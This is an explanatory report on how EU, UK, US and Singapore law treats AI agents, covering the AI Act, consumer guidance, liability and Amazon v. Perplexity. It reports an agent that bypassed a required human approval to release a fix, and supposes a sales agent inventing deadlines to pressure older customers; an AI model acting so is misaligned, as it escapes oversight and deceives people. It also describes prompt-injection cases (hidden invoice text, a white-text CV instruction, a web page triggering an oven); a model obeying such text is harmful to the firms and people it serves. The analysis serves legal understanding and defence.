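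## What the EU AI Act requires for agents

No EU rule requires the furniture firm to test its office manager with fake payment requests. The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems, starting in December 2027. Some of the Act's other duties already apply to agents.

The Act has no category for agents, but the European Commission takes the preliminary view that the Act's existing definitions cover them. It expects that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission says "typically" because people use "agent" for different kinds of software. It has also invited bids for work on testing agents' safety and security. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents in November as a possible subject for its advice.

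### The duties and their dates

The Act bans some practices, requires developers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses, and separately regulates the underlying models. Several of these sets of rules can apply to the same agent.

| Duty | Who must meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful manipulation | Developers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
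| Duties for general-purpose models | Model developers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Developers of AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Developers of AI systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | Developers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
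| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Developers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the Annex III duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The Omnibus's recitals cite late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

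Most of the harmonised standards for the Act have not been published yet. They matter because a system built to one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. A company building a recruitment agent today therefore has no official standard for how much human oversight or protection against hijacking is enough.

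High-risk systems already on the market also get a grace period, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified its scope. These systems stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. An agent may not stay exempt for long, because a vendor that replaces the underlying model will struggle to argue that the design is the same.

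Companies that break a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small ones.

### Harmful manipulation

Article 5 bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation to do so.

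The ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour, even if the developer did not intend this effect. This matters for agents because they choose their own methods. Suppose an insurer tells an agent to sell more policies, and the agent learns that older customers sign quickly if it invents a deadline. The ban could apply if those customers suffer serious losses, although nobody at the insurer asked for false deadlines. The Commission therefore advises that developers may need to design safeguards into agents.

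Ordinary sales pressure will rarely meet the test of significant harm. The ban also does not cover prompt injection as such, because it protects people from manipulation by AI systems, and the attacker in the timber merchant fraud manipulated a model.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50 requires developers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty falls on the software company that sells the purchasing agent. It would fall on the furniture firm only if the firm had built the agent itself.

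The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the AI Act's transparency duty to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. Under the guidelines, these agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting.

In its ninth tool call, the purchasing agent emails a supplier to confirm payment. Someone at the supplier may read the email and reply, so the email should say that it comes from an AI agent, for example in a label at the top that also names the furniture firm. The Commission does not accept a notice buried in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" as sufficient. The duty does not apply if the office manager properly reviews the email and sends it personally, but it still applies if someone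 merely could have reviewed it.

Exchanges between two agents are exempt if their output is not meant to reach a person. But the software company usually can't know whether a supplier's mailbox belongs to a clerk or another agent. In that case, the Commission wants the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. Labelling every outgoing email is the easy way to comply.

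What the agent has to tell the office manager is less clear. Article 50 requires no disclosure where it is obvious that a person is dealing with AI, and one of the Commission's examples is an internal procurement assistant for trained staff. But the Commission also expects agents to identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation, and at every new interaction. The exception presumably prevails because it is in the Act itself. In any case, an agent that asks for approval has to identify itself in some way.

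The requirement to name the person behind the agent goes further than the wording of Article 50, which requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission argues that the requirement is needed to make clear who delegated authority and who is accountable. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could decide that the Commission has read too much into the Article. Read literally, the requirement would also stop a consumer's agent from asking a shop for a price anonymously, which is another example of how identifying agents can reduce privacy.

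A label does not prove an agent's identity either, because a thief can write "AI agent of the furniture firm" at the top of an email as easily as the real agent. The Commission encourages agents to disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. It suggests using the EU's digital identity wallets, which could store proof of an agent's identity and authorisations, much like the delegation credentials described earlier.

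One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough to tell people they are dealing with AI. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice, and where people need to stay aware of what an agent is doing and keep control of it. An agent must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks.

Developers outside the EU have the same duty if they sell in the EU or if people there use their system's output, but the Commission allows for incidental or unforeseeable use. That allowance might cover a British software company whose customer happens to email one timber yard in Cork, but it would not cover a company that markets its agent to importers.

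The Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, two weeks before the duty began to apply. *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the wording on agents among the points of scope that the final version addresses.

### Which agents are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Agents that do office work are more likely to fall under Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

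The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply the list. They will not be binding even when final. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), an issue of the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date. The Commission had apparently not adopted them by early December.

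#### The purchasing agent

Suppose the furniture maker has opened its Dublin branch, so the Act applies to it as a deployer. Its purchasing agent checks and pays invoices. Annex III does not list this use, so the agent is not high-risk.

That could change if the firm also let the agent choose suppliers. Some suppliers, such as upholsterers, may be self-employed, and Annex III covers the selection of self-employed people for work. In a footnote, the European Commission distinguishes between evaluating an offer and evaluating the person who made it. An agent that compares quotes on price and delivery date is not high-risk, even if a sole trader sent one of them, but it would become high-risk if it in effect rejected upholsterers because of their work history.

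The Act doesn't require logs, human oversight or protection against prompt injection for the agent as it stands, even though it can spend £2,000 at a time. The software company has to make the agent identify itself. The branch has to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it. The Omnibus softened this duty, which was previously to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Neither duty would have prevented the timber merchant fraud.

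#### The recruitment agent

Suppose the branch buys a second agent, which reads job applications, scores them and invites five people to an interview. Annex III lists systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, so this agent is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve a person's finished work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. An agent that scores candidates fits none of these exemptions. They also don't cover any system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work.

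The developer cannot avoid the high-risk category by having a recruiter approve each invitation, because in the Commission's view human involvement does not change what a system is for. Human involvement may help show that the system's task is only preparatory, but a ranking of candidates already influences the decision.

Splitting the work among several agents doesn't avoid the high-risk rules either. The Commission assesses linked components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, and it explicitly extends this to agentic systems. For example, one agent might turn CVs into a table, another score the rows and a third send the invitations. The first could qualify for an exemption by itself because it does little more than change a format, but the Commission would assess all three as one system.

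The draft is inconsistent about when a procedural component loses its exemption. One paragraph lets the component keep it if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into a decision about an individual. Another seems to remove the exemption just because the component is part of an interconnected system, such as an agentic one. Under that wording, a tool that files documents could become high-risk because an agent in the same system ranks candidates. The first reading makes more sense, and the Commission should confirm it in the final text.

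A developer that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and must register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept both duties but reduced the information the developer must register.

### What the high-risk duties involve

From December 2027, the duties for the recruitment agent will divide roughly like this.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including from foreseeable misuse | Follow the instructions, monitor the agent, and stop using it if it presents a serious risk |
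| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the agent so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the training and authority to do this |
| Robustness and cybersecurity | Make the agent resistant to errors and attacks | Operate it within the limits set out in the instructions |
| Information | Write instructions for the deployer | Tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system |

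The developer also has to assess whether the system complies before selling it. For recruitment systems, the developer can do this without an outside body.

Article 14 requires human oversight suited to the risks, the context and the system's autonomy, but it does not require a person to approve every action. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system, and they must remain aware of automation bias. A recruiter who sees only the recruitment agent's five invitations can catch a bad one but cannot tell that the agent wrongly rejected someone else. The developer would have to show the rejected applications too, or at least a sample, and the branch would have to give someone time to read them.

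Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Developers must protect the system against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make the model err. The Article does not mention prompt injection, but a job applicant who writes "rank this candidate first" in white text on a white page supplies such an input.

The word "appropriate" makes this duty workable, since nobody knows how to prevent every prompt injection, but it leaves a lot open to dispute until there are standards. A developer could reasonably defend an agent that sometimes follows hidden instructions in a CV, as long as ordinary code strips out invisible characters and a person checks surprising scores. It would be harder to defend an agent that nobody had tested with a hostile CV.

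A high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 where the two sets of requirements overlap.

Some deployers, such as public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a high-risk system. The Commission is taking comments on a draft form for this assessment until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk. A hospital that uses an agent to help hire nurses would have to complete the form, but a furniture maker that uses one to help hire a joiner normally would not.

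### When a user gives a general agent a high-risk task

Many agents are built for general use. Suppose the Dublin branch subscribes to an office agent that drafts letters, books travel and sorts files. The office manager then gives it 60 job applications and asks for the best five.

Who is responsible depends first on how the developer has described the product. If the developer advertises the agent for any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats recruitment as part of the agent's intended purpose, especially where such use is feasible and foreseeable. The agent is then high-risk from the day it goes on sale, so the developer has all the developer's duties in the table above and the branch has the deployer's. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service does not exempt a developer whose advertisements show the agent sorting CVs.

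If the developer has clearly excluded recruitment in all its materials, responsibility can pass to the furniture maker's branch. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The furniture maker would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a compliance assessment for software whose workings it cannot see. The original developer would normally have to help. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that this obligation does not apply if the developer expressly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

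It is unclear whether typing a request is enough to change an agent's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by what the developer specifies, and it has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. If the office manager's request is only misuse, the agent never becomes high-risk and nobody has high-risk duties, even though it has ranked 60 people. If the request does change the purpose, a small firm can become a provider by typing a single request.

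Neither result is attractive. A sensible test would be whether the branch has adopted the agent for recruitment, for example by saving a set of instructions and reusing them for every vacancy. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which might settle the matter.

### Duties on the underlying model

The AI laboratory whose model runs the purchasing agent also has duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation and give the companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, with some exceptions for open-source models. The software company needs this information to decide what the agent can safely do.

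The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, and notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model trained with less computing power could therefore qualify because it is unusually good at running agents.

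Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Signatories have to consider whether a model can act autonomously and plan far ahead, what tools it can access, how much human oversight it has and how it interacts with other AI systems. They should test it with software and tools similar to those it will have in practice. The code's possible safeguards include techniques for making groups of agents safer, such as ways to identify models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

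The code also requires signatories to assign four roles within the company: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

Following the code is a practical way to show compliance, but it does not create the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would. By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

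These duties apply however customers use the model, so they are the part of the Act best suited to agents. But compliance is hard to verify. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other organisations complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers report about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has started to use its powers, and has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents.

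The model duties do little to help the furniture firm directly, because they concern large-scale harm, such as a model that helps with serious cyberattacks. A developer could meet all of them and still supply a model that pays one fraudulent invoice in a hundred.

The Commission's AI Office generally supervises an agent if the same company or corporate group develops both the agent and its model. It also supervises agents built into very large online platforms and search engines. The purchasing agent runs on another company's model, so a national authority would supervise it.

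### Does a fixed purpose suit an agent?

The high-risk rules depend on the purpose that a developer states before selling a system. This works better for a program that only sorts CVs than for an agent. The critique *Mind The Gap* describes how agents can take routes that nobody programmed, and these routes can lead to uses that Annex III lists as high-risk.

Suppose the office manager asks the general agent to get 40 chairs re-covered by June. The agent searches for upholsterers, reads their reviews and work histories, rules out most of them and writes to one. This is much the same as one of the Commission's own examples of a high-risk system, a platform that ranks self-employed service providers for customers. But the agent's developer excluded recruitment as a use, and the office manager asked only to have chairs re-covered. It would be hard to say that either of them intended the agent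 to evaluate people, even though the upholsterers it ruled out lost the work.

The Commission has not answered this objection directly, but its documents contain parts of an answer. It maintains that the Act's existing definitions are sufficient for agents. Its draft guidelines stop developers from advertising an agent for every use while disclaiming the risky ones, and from dividing a high-risk system into harmless-looking parts. The duties on models do not depend on a stated purpose. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year.

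This is a good answer to the charge that developers can escape the Act by being vague, because vagueness now counts against them. It does not deal with the chairs. It also gives developers of general agents a strong incentive to rule out use in all eight areas in everything they publish, and then leave the consequences to customers who ignore the exclusion. The draft's test is whether an exclusion is clear and consistent across the developer's materials, and enforcement by the software is not expressly part of that test. An exclusion would be more convincing if the agent also refused excluded tasks, such as ranking job applicants, although a trained refusal will sometimes fail.

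Another weakness is that Annex III does not take into account what an agent can access. A program that scores CVs is high-risk even if it can access nothing else, while the purchasing agent is not high-risk even if it can pay anyone. The reason is that the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a firm that loses money to a thief can turn to its contracts, its insurer or the courts. But as a result, the Act's strictest rules on oversight and security do not apply to many of the agents that an attacker would most like to hijack.

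The annual review cannot fully correct this. The Commission may add new uses to Annex III by itself, but only within the eight existing areas. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act again to add control of a company's bank account.

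## Responsibility for harm to customers and third parties

The AI Act's strictest duties do not cover the furniture maker's purchasing agent, so anyone the agent harms must rely mostly on older law, such as consumer protection, contract and negligence. Regulators largely agree that, under consumer protection law, a firm is responsible for its agent as it is for an employee, even if another company built the agent.

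The CMA stated the rule in nearly those words in March 2026, and the DRCF agreed the same month that an agent's autonomy does not change the firm's responsibility. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson of the UK's data protection regulator as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". Conventus Law notes that organisations in Singapore remain accountable whether they train their own agents or use a third party's. The US has no federal AI statute, but according to Access Partnership's *Who’s responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission applies its general ban on unfair or deceptive practices to AI.

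The rule makes sense for consumers. A customer usually doesn't know which company built a shop's agent and has no contract with that company, while the shop chose the agent and profits from it.

It is much less clear who pays when an agent harms a supplier, a bystander or the firm that uses it. When Josephine Teo announced Singapore's framework in January, she said that consumer law still applied but that it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's errors, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*.

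### What the CMA expects of businesses

Suppose the furniture firm also sells benches online and uses a second agent to handle refund requests. A customer's bench splits 20 days after delivery. UK law generally gives online shoppers 14 days to change their minds and a separate 30 days to reject faulty goods. If the agent's instructions mention only the 14-day limit, it will refuse a refund that the firm owes.

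The CMA uses refunds as one of its examples. It expects a business to consider first whether to label the agent. A label is necessary if people might decide differently knowing that they are dealing with AI, which is a narrower test than the one in the EU's AI Act. The business must also not exaggerate what its AI can do.

Next, the business should "train" the agent to comply with consumer law. The CMA uses "train" loosely. A furniture maker cannot retrain an AI laboratory's model, but it can give the agent time limits and its own returns policy, then test it on invented requests before customers use it. If the software company has done this work, the furniture maker still has to check it.

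Once the agent is running, the CMA wants "a human in the loop, actively checking" its decisions. In the refund example, someone with appropriate experience has to review exchanges regularly but doesn't have to approve every refund. A weekly sample would probably be enough, and it would reveal the missing 30-day rule as long as it included some exchanges about faulty goods.

The business then has to correct problems quickly, for example by changing the agent's instructions. The CMA considers speed especially important when an agent deals with large numbers of people or with vulnerable customers. An agent with a bad instruction may wrongly refuse every similar refund request until somebody notices, while a forgetful employee might refuse only a few.

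The CMA applies the same approach to other uses. An agent that runs a marketing campaign must give prices that include all unavoidable charges, and must label paid endorsements. An agent that finds the cheapest deals must make clear how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results, and any links with suppliers.

None of these steps is a defence to the customer's own claim, so the firm owes her the refund however carefully it tested the agent. Good testing and quick correction mainly reduce the number of customers harmed, and presumably make a large fine less likely.

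The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and make it compensate consumers. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports more than £11.8 million in fines and £2.3 million in redress since April 2026, from consumer cases of all kinds.

The guidance appears unchanged since March. When the CMA (2026) commented on Meta's new agent in November, it referred businesses to the guidance from "earlier this year" and mentioned no revision.

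### Personal agents and the regulators' letter

The March guidance mostly concerns agents that a business uses to deal with its customers. A personal AI agent acts for the customer, although another business supplies it.

The DRCF's joint statement of 30 October explains how existing law applies to these agents and how the four regulators will work together on them. A company that offers a holiday-booking agent, for example, should be able to say whether the customer can see what the agent is doing, what it may agree to without asking, and where it sends passport details. It would also need to know whether hotel commissions affect the agent's choices, who is responsible for a wrong booking, and how the customer gets a refund.

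On 16 November the DRCF's members then sent their letter to the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the minister for AI. In a passage that Loosemore quotes, they acknowledge that some firms "have engaged early and constructively" but complain that others have not been consistently early or open with all the relevant regulators. Early engagement matters because consumer law does not require a company to show the CMA a product before launch. By the time a regulator sees a problem, many people may already have given the agent access to their email and bank accounts.

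Loosemore criticises ministers because nobody senior in government has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens, and fears that technology companies will set the rules by default. The criticism is fair, because a mistaken benefits claim can do more damage than a mistaken hotel booking.

Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK on 24 November, eight days after the letter. The CMA had been in talks with Meta for several weeks, and those talks continue. Meta made its terms and conditions fairer as a result, though the CMA did not say which terms changed.

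The CMA expects suppliers to explain an agent's risks when people sign up and again while they use it, including the implications of giving it more access or autonomy. Users must be able to control the agent easily. The terms must match the advertising and must not surprise users about who is responsible when something goes wrong. A company that advertises an agent as able to shop unsupervised will therefore struggle to rely on a clause that makes the customer check every purchase.

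The CMA also advises consumers to check their settings regularly and perhaps start by giving an agent little autonomy. This advice is sensible, but it cannot protect consumers much, because suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent fails.

### Contracts that an agent makes by mistake

If the office manager needs 40 litres of teak oil and the purchasing agent orders 400 from a supplier's website, the firm will probably have to pay for all of it. Courts generally judge an agreement by how it appears to the other side, and the supplier has no reason to doubt that a furniture maker wants 400 litres. The lack of human review doesn't change this, because nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two computer programs can form a contract on their own.

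The law may release a party from its mistake if the other side knew about it. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) explains that this rule is hard to apply when both sides use software. The discussion paper summarises the views of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials in Singapore, and creates no duties.

Its main example is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and had failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. As a result, B2C2's trading program sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to reverse the trades. The majority judged the case by what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program. The programmer did not know of the mistake, so the majority held that the trades were binding. A minority would have asked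 whether a reasonable trader who saw the trades would have thought they were a serious error.

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same trades. An AI agent may make a choice that its programmer never considered, so the majority's test fits it badly. Applied literally, that test would make almost every mistaken contract binding, since the programmer would almost never know about the mistake. The minority's test would give fairer results in extreme cases but leave traders less certain that a deal is final. Neither test would help with the teak oil, because 400 litres is a plausible order.

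A firm can protect itself better by contract. IMDA describes a company that reviews its agents' purchases once a week and negotiates a right to reverse any of them within that week. A large buyer might get such a clause, but a small furniture maker that orders on a website's standard terms probably won't.

Consumers have more protection, because the UK's 14-day right to cancel online purchases covers most goods, including those that a personal agent ordered by mistake. It does not cover hotel rooms for particular dates or most travel tickets, which companies often show their agents booking.

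### Blaming the AI

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. Another page of the website stated the policy correctly.

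In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also found that the customer, Moffatt, did not have to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

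The case concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that acted on it, and the small-claims tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But the tribunal's reasoning fits agents well. If Air Canada's chatbot had been able to issue tickets and refunds, the airline would have found it even harder to argue that the chatbot was a separate entity.

California has since barred a similar argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers the AI laboratory, the software company and the firm that uses the agent, but it does not make any of them automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove the case, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the blame with others. A software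 company sued over a prompt injection could therefore still blame the attacker.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

An employer in England can be liable for an employee's carelessness even if it hired, trained and supervised the employee well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The injured person has to prove that the employee was careless, but not that the employer was.

An AI agent cannot be legally negligent because it owes nobody a duty. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* notes that agents have no legal personality in most jurisdictions, so a court has to attribute liability to a person or company. According to Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI*, vicarious liability and the law of agency do not work well when there is no obvious human agent. The claimant usually has to show that the firm itself was negligent, for example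 in how it chose the agent, set its permissions or monitored it.

The victim of a firm's AI agent can therefore be worse off than the victim of its bookkeeper. Suppose each sends a rude and false email that makes a supplier's biggest customer leave. If the bookkeeper was careless, the firm may have to pay even though it did nothing wrong itself. If the agent sent the email, the firm can reply that it bought a reputable product and tested it properly. The employee rule holds in consumer law because many consumer duties apply directly to the business, regardless of fault, but it has little force as a legal test elsewhere.

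Most of the group behind IMDA's paper thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases. To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused a loss that was not too remote. All three are hard to prove when an agent causes the loss, because agents do things nobody expects. One member described an agent that had fixed a software bug but needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval and released the fix.

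An agent's unpredictability may help defendants less than it seems, because courts usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. In the paper's example, a company can foresee that its trading agent may cause financial loss, even if it doesn't foresee the agent stealing from other users' accounts. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who uses one accepts that risk. Under this view, foreseeability would barely limit liability, though the rule would discourage firms from giving agents more freedom than a task needs.

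In the US, responsibility may also depend on which state's law applies. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) starts from the Restatements, scholarly summaries of American common law, because rules on negligence and agency are not uniform across states.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

EU countries have had strict liability for defective products since the 1980s. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. A revised Directive extends this liability to software, including AI. It covers products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law. It does not apply in Britain, but British companies that sell software in the EU have to take it into account.

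Suppose a consumer's personal agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, turns on the oven in an empty flat and starts a fire. Under the Directive, the consumer could claim compensation from the agent's developer, and possibly from the AI laboratory as the maker of a defective component. The attacker's involvement would not reduce what either of them owes the consumer.

The dispute would be about whether the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. A developer could argue that nobody can prevent every prompt injection, but would find it harder to explain why the agent could turn on an oven without asking anyone after reading a stranger's web page. The Directive has a defence for defects nobody could have discovered at the time, but it probably wouldn't apply, because security researchers have been writing about prompt injection for years.

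The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Access Partnership highlights its duties to disclose evidence and its presumptions in the claimant's favour. A court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. Singapore has nothing similar for AI, and the lawyers IMDA consulted cautioned against copying such laws without further study.

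The new rules do little for victims of payment fraud. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or for damage to property used only for work. The furniture firm could not use the rules to recover the £1,480 it paid to a thief.

### Agents that enter a website against its owner's wishes

So far the harm has come from what an agent agrees to, tells people or breaks, but a website owner may also object to the agent's mere presence. In the leading case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the parties dispute whether the customer's permission is enough to let the agent use the site.

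The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose built-in assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use an identifying label (a user-agent string) that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US federal law against unauthorised computer access, and a similar Californian law.

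Amazon argued that a customer can let somebody use their account but cannot authorize entry to Amazon's computers. District Judge Maxine Chesney accepted this in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas and destroy its copies of Amazon's data while the case continued.

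The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended that order and then set it aside on 4 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Act applies to AI agents. The court held that it is probably the user, not Perplexity, who "accesses" Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool, so it did not need to decide whose permission mattered more.

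This conclusion depended on how the assistant works. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court says the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The court adds that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the result in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute and two civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the two laws.

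Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. This latest ruling leaves Perplexity free to keep shopping on Amazon for its users, but it concerns only the temporary order and does not decide Amazon's lawsuit.

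Other agents may not benefit from the ruling. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction* notes that the court limited its decision to the facts before it and set no broader principles for agentic AI. Describing an agent as the user's tool also becomes less natural as the agent becomes more autonomous. If an agent runs on its developer's servers, stores the customer's password and logs in overnight, it looks much more as if the developer is entering the site.

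A retailer can still forbid agents in its terms and close the accounts of customers who use them, though few retailers will want to penalise people for buying things. It can also try to block agents technically, but only if it can recognise them. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), who advise retailers, regard the decision as an early and influential guide to which legal responses are available.

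The decision also creates a problem for users. If the user is the one who enters the site, the user may also be breaking its rules, perhaps without knowing they exist. A consumer who asks an agent to find a cheap kettle is unlikely to have read Amazon's conditions of use.

A British court might decide differently. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if a person lacks consent for that kind of access from whoever is entitled to control it. A website owner could more easily argue under that wording that it consented to shopping by people but not by agents, although the court would still have to decide who is accessing the site.

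### Who pays for one hidden instruction

In the timber merchant fraud, hidden text in an invoice led the purchasing agent to pay £1,480 to a thief. The merchant delivered the timber and has not been paid. The furniture firm generally still owes the merchant the money, since paying a thief does not settle the debt. The merchant does not need to prove anything about AI. The firm might argue that the merchant's poor email security caused the fraud, but that would be a separate and difficult claim.

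The firm then has to try to recover the money from its bank or from one of the other parties discussed below. Payment law determines whether the bank must refund anything, and Pinsent Masons considers it unclear how that law applies to agents.

| Party | What it controlled | Case against it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The hidden text | Fraud | Nobody can find the attacker, or the money is gone |
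| AI laboratory (model developer) | The model's resistance to hidden instructions | It overstated that resistance or concealed known weaknesses | It has no contract with the firm, and no laboratory can prevent every attack |
| Software company (agent developer) | The code that handles each tool call | Its code allowed payment to an account that was not on file | Its contract probably excludes or caps its liability |
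| Furniture firm (deployer) | Permissions, limits and supervision | It gave the agent broad rights and let it pay without review | Nothing much, since it already bears the loss |

The attacker deserves most of the blame but will probably pay nothing. Of the others, the software company seems the most responsible, because a simple check against the supplier file would have stopped the payment. That changes if the software company offered the check and the firm switched it off to save time. The case against the laboratory is even weaker in England, where courts rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial loss between parties that have had no dealings with each other.

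Who bears a loss often depends more on the contract than on who was at fault. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that contracts will remain the main way businesses divide responsibility between them, with negligence law filling the gaps. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), many suppliers provide agents "as is" and disclaim responsibility for accuracy and fitness for purpose. The customer then bears the cost when an agent wrongly authorises a supplier payment, possibly even if the customer configured the agent correctly.

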